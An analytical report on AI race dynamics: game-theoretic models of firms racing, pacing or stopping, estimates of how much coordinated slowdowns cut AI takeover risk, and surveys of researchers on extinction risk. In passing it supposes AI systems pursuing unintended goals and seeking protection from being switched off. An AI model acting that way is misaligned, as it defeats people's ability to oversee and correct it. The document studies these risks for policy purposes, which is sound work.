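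In the example, the value of breaking away in secret is 12.5 − 4.8 × e^(−0.08L), where L is the lag in years. With almost no lag, this is 7.7, the value of racing together. It rises with the lag and reaches 10, the value of pacing, at 8.2 years. Pacing is stable if the lag is shorter than that.

However, the limit is very sensitive to the hazard, and falls to about a year when the hazard is 0.055, just above the lower cutoff. It also depends on how fast the industry moves. If every rate in the original example were ten times as high, the limit would be ten months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable however long the lag is. But with any lag at all, racing can also persist there, because a firm that slows down alone does not stop its rival from pushing the frontier forward.

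The AI industry's lag between internal and public models is hard to express in months. In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton used a chart from the evaluation group METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, which does not translate directly into months. The gap may well grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only 20% expected a public release.

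Keeping a dangerous model from the public may be wise, but it also hides the company's progress from its rivals. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, staff at both companies worry that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton would likewise let companies use only released models for their own research. Either rule would shorten the time that progress stays hidden, but it would also press companies to release models sooner.

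Outside evaluators working within a company could reveal its progress even when it has not released a model. Without them, even governments may know little about that progress. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, so they don't know enough to demand more information.

Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the problem of secret racing, because a hidden capability in their model has no effect until it is released. In reality, an unreleased model can help build the next one, so a company that raced in secret might pull ahead faster and faster.

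### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms whose only options are to race or stop. Stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

Suppose α and β are 0.20 and 0.10 as before, and the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and doubles with every year of racing. Acting together, the firms would stop after one year, when the hazard reaches 0.10 and cancels out the growth in their joint profits. But if one firm stopped then, the other would gain by continuing until the hazard reached 0.20, that firm's rate of profit growth. Both firms therefore race for two years. The chance of a disaster over those two years is 19%, compared with 7% if they had stopped after one.

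Competition makes the firms continue for too long, but they still stop before ruin. At a hazard of 0.20, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither has a reason to continue. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves fewer that might continue.

This reasoning depends on firms having some trust in each other and learning quickly when a rival has stopped. If the hazard were a constant 0.25 a year, each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did too. But if a firm took more than five years on average to learn that its rival had stopped, racing forever would also be an equilibrium. If firms learned sooner than that, both would eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

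Now suppose each firm sees a 40% chance that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Getting news of a rival's stop sooner can then do harm. If the news takes longer than about 5.7 years to arrive, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 2.2 and 5.7 years, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first and trusting a rational rival to follow is worthwhile only if the news takes less than 2.2 years.

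Better monitoring may therefore still not be good enough when trust is limited. The problem is less severe when firms can change speed freely, because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't follow, losing only some ground. This is a reason to prefer pacing, or a pause that either side can end, to a permanent stop.

### Why danger deters here but not in the suicide region

Tan found that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether players race, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a greater danger favours restraint. This is partly because Tan's race ends with a single, irreversible deployment, so the threat of a rival's response cannot deter a player. Fudenberg and Koh's firms act continuously and can see each other's moves, so a rival can respond, which reduces the 12.5 from racing alone to 7.7.

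The models also differ in whether holding back makes anyone safer. In Tan's model it does not, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that races while its rival keeps pacing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. If that danger is great enough, it deters the firm from racing even without retaliation. At a hazard of 0.12, racing would be worth 8.3 to the firm even if its rival kept pacing, less than the 10 from pacing.

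In Gan's model, companies also cannot respond to each other. Each chooses one constant share of compute for capability research, and arriving early makes it easier to win a prize at the end of the takeoff period. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold. At the best joint pace, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.0025, but a company competing for the prize would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by 0.083. This result does not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's, because Gan's companies cannot punish a broken pledge by speeding up, but it shows how much Fudenberg and Koh's optimism depends on rivals being able to see each other's actions and respond in time.

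Slowing down voluntarily is harder when there are more competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms, and two firms that slowed down together would still have to worry about a third. In Gan's model, the smallest reduction in hazard for which a company would accept a month's delay rises from 0.050 with two companies to 0.106 with four.

### A race that could end

When rivals cooperate, it is usually because they expect to deal with each other again. According to the folk theorem in game theory, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it if anyone cheats. The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this doesn't apply to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Whoever builds it first might gain such an advantage that the others have to give up. The others couldn't then punish the winner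 for cheating, so the threat wouldn't deter anyone.

A game with a 5% chance of ending after each round is certain to end eventually, but its players can still sustain cooperation, because the risk of an ending works like a higher discount rate. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that cooperation requires some chance of the game lasting forever. Its better point is that a player can choose to end this game by winning it. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this possibility, because a firm can build a lasting lead but its rival always stays in business.

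Suppose a firm in the example could race in secret and win outright before its rival noticed, and that winning was worth 20 times its current annual profit. Pacing is worth 10 times that profit, so a firm that cared only about profit would cheat unless the chance of a disaster was above 50%. If winning were worth 100 times its annual profit, the chance would have to be above 90%. So the objection is sound as far as punishment is concerned, and a large enough final prize would break the kind of cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

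It does not follow that every player would cheat. As a commenter on the essay replied, the AI itself might be the only winner, in which case the cheat loses along with everyone else. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026) makes this precise with a game that the players play only once and in which the winner takes all. If winning is worth W, doom costs D and nothing happens if nobody builds, then mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the chance of doom is above

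W/(W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to be above 50% for developers to slow down without a threat of punishment. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be above 10%.

The cost of losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, but it affects how confident a player must be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Suppose that winning is worth 1, doom costs 9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing costs 1, a player should hold back when it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will too. If losing costs 5, the figure rises to 71%. Two governments that fear each other's victory could therefore both prefer a joint pause and still not start one, because neither is confident enough that the other would join.

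Players may also value the outcomes very differently. A commenter on the post noted that superintelligence might let a leader who would otherwise die of old age live almost indefinitely, which makes winning far more attractive. A player's position in the race matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and includes a case in which the state that is ahead prefers to pause because it fears catastrophe, while the state that is behind still prefers to race and close the gap.

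A commenter replying to *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argued that a pause gives people time to make AI safer, but that the temptation to cheat would return as they succeeded. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause that cut the chance of doom from 20% to 9% would remove more than half of the danger, but it would also turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because developers would again expect to gain by racing.

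## How much lower are the risk estimates under coordination than under racing?

If developers slowed down together, the danger might fall by a lot or by very little. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three companies race, and calculates that it would fall to 6% if all three were bound by the same limit on speed. Most specialists who have estimated the effect of restraint directly expect more danger to remain than that.

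### Where the 75% comes from

Gan took the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the document's worked example, outside assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped the risk each company could take, the chance would fall to around 40%, with the United States still ahead of China.

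The group gives these numbers only "for the sake of example", and they are rough. It says that for three companies, the 40% means an average risk of roughly 1% a month. If each company has that monthly risk, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, which is less time than the takeoff would last at full speed.

Gan uses the 75% figure to set the risk at full speed and the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces that risk. To set that rate, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project did not have such a pause in mind. All the reductions in risk that follow are therefore extrapolations from one illustrative guess about what more caution would achieve.

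### What one more month of delay costs a company

When the companies in the model race, each uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety stays at 5% in the main version, so a company that slows down gives the freed compute to customers. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the speed of progress. But by the end of the takeoff period, help from better AI makes progress ten times as fast as at the start, for the same compute.

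The danger follows the hazard formula given earlier. At full speed, the total is split equally between state hazard and step hazard, and three quarters of it comes in roughly the last three months.

A catastrophe at any of the companies leaves all of them with nothing. Otherwise, each ends up with a business worth, say, 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3. The prize's share of the industry's total value, π, is then 0.5. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The companies discount future value by r = 0.25% a month.

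Suppose one of the three companies considers another month of delay. Discounting would cost it 0.25% of its expected value, and worse odds of winning the prize would cost it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. In return, the total hazard would fall, but only by a third as much as it would if all three companies waited. The company therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (A cut of 1% here means that the total hazard, H, falls by 0.01.) With N companies, this hurdle is

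Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

which in this case is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%.

Under a common rule, all three companies wait, so no company's odds of winning change and the full reduction in hazard counts as a benefit. Another month of waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25%. Under racing, the required reduction is 33 times as large.

Gan chose the value of κ, rather than measuring it, so that racing companies would put exactly half of their compute into capability research. Discounting and the shared hazard explain 0.75% of the hurdle, and the prize has to account for the rest. Real companies may race for other reasons, perhaps because their leaders think the danger is smaller or want the benefits of AI sooner. This method would attribute the effect of those reasons to the prize.

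### Racing and the common rule

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
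| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race, κ half as large | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

The first row lists the inputs, and the other rows list the results. The common rule is the pace that would be best for the three companies jointly. It doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

Most of the improvement comes from a very long delay. A rule that halved the research share to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 66%, and a rule that cut the share to 5% would lower the chance to 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the row with a 12-month limit is probably the best guide to what one country could do alone. In that row, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

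That is worse than the 40% Gan assumes for a 12-month pause, although both delay the end of takeoff by a year. A pause at the start gives safety researchers the whole year before any new capability arrives. A constant slower pace builds up the delay gradually and makes the final, most dangerous stage last about a quarter longer.

The 6% depends on two trends lasting almost six years. Compute has to keep doubling every six months, which gives each company about 2,900 times its starting amount by month 69. That growth is why cutting the research share by a factor of about 800 makes takeoff less than four times as long. Safety researchers also have to keep learning at a constant rate for the extra 51 months to cut the hazard at the final stage by about 99%. The original guess was about the effect of a single year, and the model doesn't allow for the easy discoveries coming first.

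### Is the prize to blame?

Gan also attributes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% to competition for the prize. If a lottery decided who won it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%.

If the companies instead kept competing for the prize, but each took full account of the hazard from its own research rather than only a third of it, they would put 3.1% of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. Removing the prize after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

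The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. When companies ignore two thirds of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, carries three times as much weight. Dealing with either force would therefore remove more than half of the danger, but the companies would still go faster than under the common rule.

The estimated risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. These results assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the increase is entirely due to competition. If each new company adds its own hazard, risk also rises for that reason.

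### When only one company slows down

The next table shows what happens when one of the three companies cuts its research share and the other two respond in their own best interest.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

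One company's restraint brings 27% to 30% of the improvement that a common rule at the same share would bring. Most of this comes from the company's own slowing. If its rivals kept racing at 50%, a company that slowed to 0.06% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 61%. When the rivals slow too, the chance falls by another 4 percentage points.

Even so, 57% would be a large improvement for one company to achieve alone, but it may be too optimistic. Gan assumes that each company's research creates a third of the hazard at full speed. If the danger comes mainly from whichever company is ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that drops back removes much less of it. How rivals respond matters too, and it depends on the size of the prize. Rivals do not react to a very small slowdown when the prize is worth three times a company's other business, as it is here, but they would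 speed up if the prize were smaller.

### Publishing everything

If all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even with no limit on speed. They would all work from the same frontier, so moving faster would not help any of them win the prize. Extra research by one company would bring everyone's arrival forward a third as much as if all three did the same, and would add a third as much hazard. Each company would therefore weigh time against danger in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

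Real publication would fall short of this. A company that published late would keep a head start, and it could withhold its best results. Foreign rivals could also read whatever it published. The AI Futures Project favours complete openness about AI research within an international deal, but is less keen on the United States adopting such openness alone. The hazard in Gan's model also covers only AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, so the calculation leaves out the risk that people might use published methods to do harm.

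### More safety work, faster racing

Safety research makes each new step less dangerous, which gives racing companies less reason to hold back. The table shows the effect of requiring every company to spend more of its compute on safety.

| Compute for safety research | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
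| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

More safety work makes racing safer, but racing with five times as much is still far more dangerous than following a common rule. Gan applies this result to the audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which might increase safety effort.

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. If safety knowledge grew 25% faster and the companies kept the same research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the gain is lost.

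The model probably exaggerates this effect. Its companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so taking compute away from customers costs them nothing. With 25% of compute going to safety, the racing companies in the table stop serving customers altogether, but a real company that did this would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Where the model does not fit

If a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose to put half of their compute into research. The median is between 9 and 18 months in the AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites. A shorter takeoff has the same total danger spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more hazard. In a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, waiting one more month lowers the total hazard by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it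 by 0.026 through longer exposure. In a 9-month takeoff, the reduction is almost the same, but the increase is 0.064. A company would then do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it could.

If κ stays at 0.075, companies facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77% or 79%, respectively. A common rule still brings that chance below 10%. A short takeoff therefore weakens the explanation for the companies' current speed more than it weakens the case for a common rule.

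The fit also fails if the 12-month pause leaves the risk above about 49%, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the full-speed hazard. Waiting does less good in both cases.

It also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Discounting and the shared hazard would then push companies past a 50% research share even without a prize. This limitation matters because companies act on their own beliefs about the danger. If their leaders privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the prize may have little to do with why they race.

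Gan repeats the calculation assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 10% chance, instead of 40%, after a 12-month pause. The chance of catastrophe under the common rule is then 3.8%. Under the rule, the companies put 0.72% of their compute into capability research, which by the model's formula makes the takeoff period about 48 months. The rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original calculation, but this is still most of the risk. The racing hurdle is only about 7 times the common rule's, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%.

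### What specialists estimate directly

Some specialists have estimated the risk under different levels of restraint without using a model. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets out five situations, from a strong international agreement to almost no effort. Charbel Raphael reproduced the estimates in a comment.

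| Plan | What happens | Chance of this situation | Chance of AI takeover if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international agreement gives about 10 years for safety work | 5% | 7% |
| B | US government secures 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | Leading company spends a lead of 2 to 9 months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | Small team inside the company works on safety with limited compute | 45% | 45% |
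| E | Almost no effort | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%. Charbel Raphael objects that Plan B neglects competition from China, which could use up the time the US government had hoped to gain.

Gan notes that Greenblatt's 75% estimate for Plan E matches the AI Futures Project's figure. The match is weak support because Plan E involves almost no safety effort, whereas Gan's racing companies put 5% of their compute into safety. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. On that reading, Greenblatt's estimate for the current race is 45%.

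Greenblatt has also become less optimistic about Plan A. He contributed to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, his risk estimates are about 19% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. Reducing the risk to 7% would require a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

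Kokotajlo's estimate is similar. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview recorded in July, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. He thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. His agreement with Greenblatt is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be, since they worked on the same scenario.

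### Why the estimates differ

The estimates start from different levels of danger, so the last column uses the formula for H to convert each pair of probabilities into the share of the total hazard that each form of restraint removes.

| Estimate | Without restraint | With restraint | Cut in total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, common rule | 75% | 6% | 96% |
| Gan, common rule, lower starting risk | 25% | 4% | 87% |
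| Gan, at most 12 months' delay | 75% | 47% | 54% |
| AI Futures Project, cap on assessed risk | 75% | 40% | 63% |
| Greenblatt, Plan D to Plan A, 2025 | 45% | 7% | 88% |
| Greenblatt, Plan D to Plan A, 2026 | 45% | 19% | 65% |
| Kokotajlo, race to Plan A | Over 50% | 15% | Over 77% |

Greenblatt's newer figures imply that a deal lasting more than a decade would remove about the same share of the hazard as the AI Futures Project expects from a cap that gains about a year. If safety researchers kept learning at the rate in Gan's model, ten extra years before the dangerous stages would remove more than 99.99% of the later hazard. So Greenblatt must expect extra time to stop helping at some point, or expect something else to go wrong.

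Gan assumes that the common rule never breaks down and that nobody evades it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes three ways a real agreement could decay. It might collapse, as arms control treaties have. One side might train a dangerous system on the estimated 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not find, although this would probably take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improved, small groups might eventually be able to build what only giant data centres can build today. All three become more likely with time, so a longer delay is not always safer.

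The estimates also cover different periods. Gan counts risk only until AI surpasses human experts in every field, assuming that AI still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. Plan A pauses at about that level and then continues to superintelligence, so Kokotajlo's 15% includes the risk from that later step, while Gan's 6% does not.

Greenblatt's plans differ in more than speed. A world with a strong agreement would probably also spend more on safety, have better-informed governments and take warning signs more seriously. The fall from 45% to 19% is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of these differences, and slowing down might account for only part of it.

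The largest disagreement is about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working on the problem with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, and he thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. If he is right, each extra year of safety research removes far less of the danger than Gan assumes. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

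## What do AI researchers say in surveys about human extinction?

Surveys reach thousands of AI researchers, most of whom do not specialise in AI risk, unlike the handful of people who estimated how much restraint would help. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. In its latest published wave, from October 2023, the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

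These figures reflect what researchers thought when ChatGPT was less than a year old. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Three versions of one question

The survey began in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two waves. In 2022, the team invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023, they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. They offered each participant $50, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%, somewhat lower than in 2016.

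Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the words that differed.

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
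| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing", with "within the next 100 years" at the end | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and suspects it may be a small part. Summaries often drop this distinction. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% "extinction risk".

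For a broader question, respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.

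In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 135, divided by nine, or 15%. The two most worried people account for 100 of those 135 points. If the last person had said 25% instead of 70%, the mean would have been 10% and the median would still have been 5%.

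The survey's mean of 16.2% is high because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. A headline that quotes the mean makes the typical researcher sound about three times as worried as they are.

The median can also mislead, because answers cluster at round numbers and a small change in opinion can make it jump. The share of people who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for the question about losing control than for the first question, but that doubled the median. The last column of the table is a better guide than either average to how common serious concern is.

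### Slower progress and more safety research

Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, as it would under a common rule. Thirty-five percent preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower. Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 39% preferred faster progress.

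Researchers may have become more cautious since, which would be unsurprising after three years of rapid progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But frontier development is narrower than global AI progress, and a researcher could want to slow only the first, so comparing the two results does not show how far opinion has moved.

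Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which the survey defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. In 2023, 70% wanted society to prioritize it more, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. Since only 35% wanted slower progress, at least a third of respondents must have wanted more safety research without a slowdown. In Gan's model, that combination leaves far more danger than a common rule does.

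Another question described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers can evidently take a small chance of disaster seriously and still think much of the public discussion is confused.

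### Other surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues compare their findings with several surveys by other teams, whose results were milder, partly because the questions differed. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who study language and computing, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely could still agree that it is plausible.

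A larger survey, by a team at University College London, reached 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question about what worried researchers most. Based on the answers, it suggested in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat.

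I'd put little weight on that inference, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible.

A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the eleven scenarios. But an open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents. The London survey is better evidence of what researchers find pressing, while the AI Impacts survey is better evidence of what they think could happen.

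A smaller survey suggests that many experts have not studied the arguments closely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the basic arguments for expecting danger from advanced AI. The idea is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

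### Who answers, and who asks

The 2023 survey exaggerates how worried the field is if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people with fewer emails to answer, and objects that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

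Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar extinction question from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean, although differences in wording, date and background probably explain some of the gap.

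AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Seniority made little difference to the answers. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, which is good evidence that the result does not come from committed safety advocates.

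The survey is weaker evidence about the 85% of invited researchers who did not take part. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A gap of ten percentage points between people who answer a survey and people who don't is plausible, so AI Impacts is too confident that the 5% median describes the whole field. The finding that concern is widespread is much safer, because even if only a quarter of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, about 30% of all invited researchers would have done so.

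Critics also point to the organisers' funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think and that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. AI Impacts says that funding for this work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that it uses much of the money to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. Funding could still influence which questions a group thinks worth asking, but the wording and sampling method are public, so critics can check them without trusting the organisers' motives.

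### How much the wording matters

Dietterich's more specific complaint is that for some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The broader question included this assumption, but the three about extinction did not. Mean answers to those three were higher, between 14.4% and 19.4% compared with 9%, so the assumption is unlikely to have inflated the results. A likelier reason for the difference is that respondents to the broader question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and so consider the good ones too.

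Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The second version does name a cause, human inability to control AI. Its median and mean estimates were both higher, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent.

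AI Impacts responds to worries about wording mainly by pointing out that it assigned the versions of the question at random. Differences between the answers therefore show the effect of the wording, and the median for every version was either 5% or 10%. 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, so it is a misreading, though a common one, that most skipped the extinction questions. Only about a quarter answered the version about the next 100 years because the others received a different version.

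However, random assignment can only test the versions the organisers used, and all of them asked for a percentage. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts responds that researchers who had a tiny number in mind would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody has repeated the finding. Both points are reasonable, but giving a random share of AI researchers the "1 in X" format with the same examples would settle the matter better.

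### Can AI researchers forecast?

Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting what it will do to the world. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data give plenty of reason to doubt the respondents' forecasts. Respondents in 2023 expected a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated until 2116, even though these are nearly the same event. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. People who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would become 50% likely put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, on average.

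Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and would rather fund research that does. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and that most of them must be wrong, since they differ so much. It defends asking anyway because governments have to act on someone's estimate, and because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI was worried. The survey refutes that claim, but it cannot establish that the true probability is 5%, and averaging more answers would not help if researchers share blind spots.

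The questions also do not specify what developers and governments will do. One respondent may have answered 5% because they expected a strict international agreement, and another because they expected a race in which safety turned out to be easy. The answers therefore cannot be compared directly with Gan's or Greenblatt's figures, or used to estimate how much a slowdown would reduce the danger.

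## What do forecasting panels and AI safety specialists predict?

Forecasting panels ask narrower questions than the AI Impacts survey did, about events that can later be checked and that have a deadline. The median expert on one panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI safety leaders give much higher figures, but for a broader kind of disaster. Neither group estimated how a pause or a treaty would change the risk.

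### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's purpose as understanding expert views on what AI can do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have.

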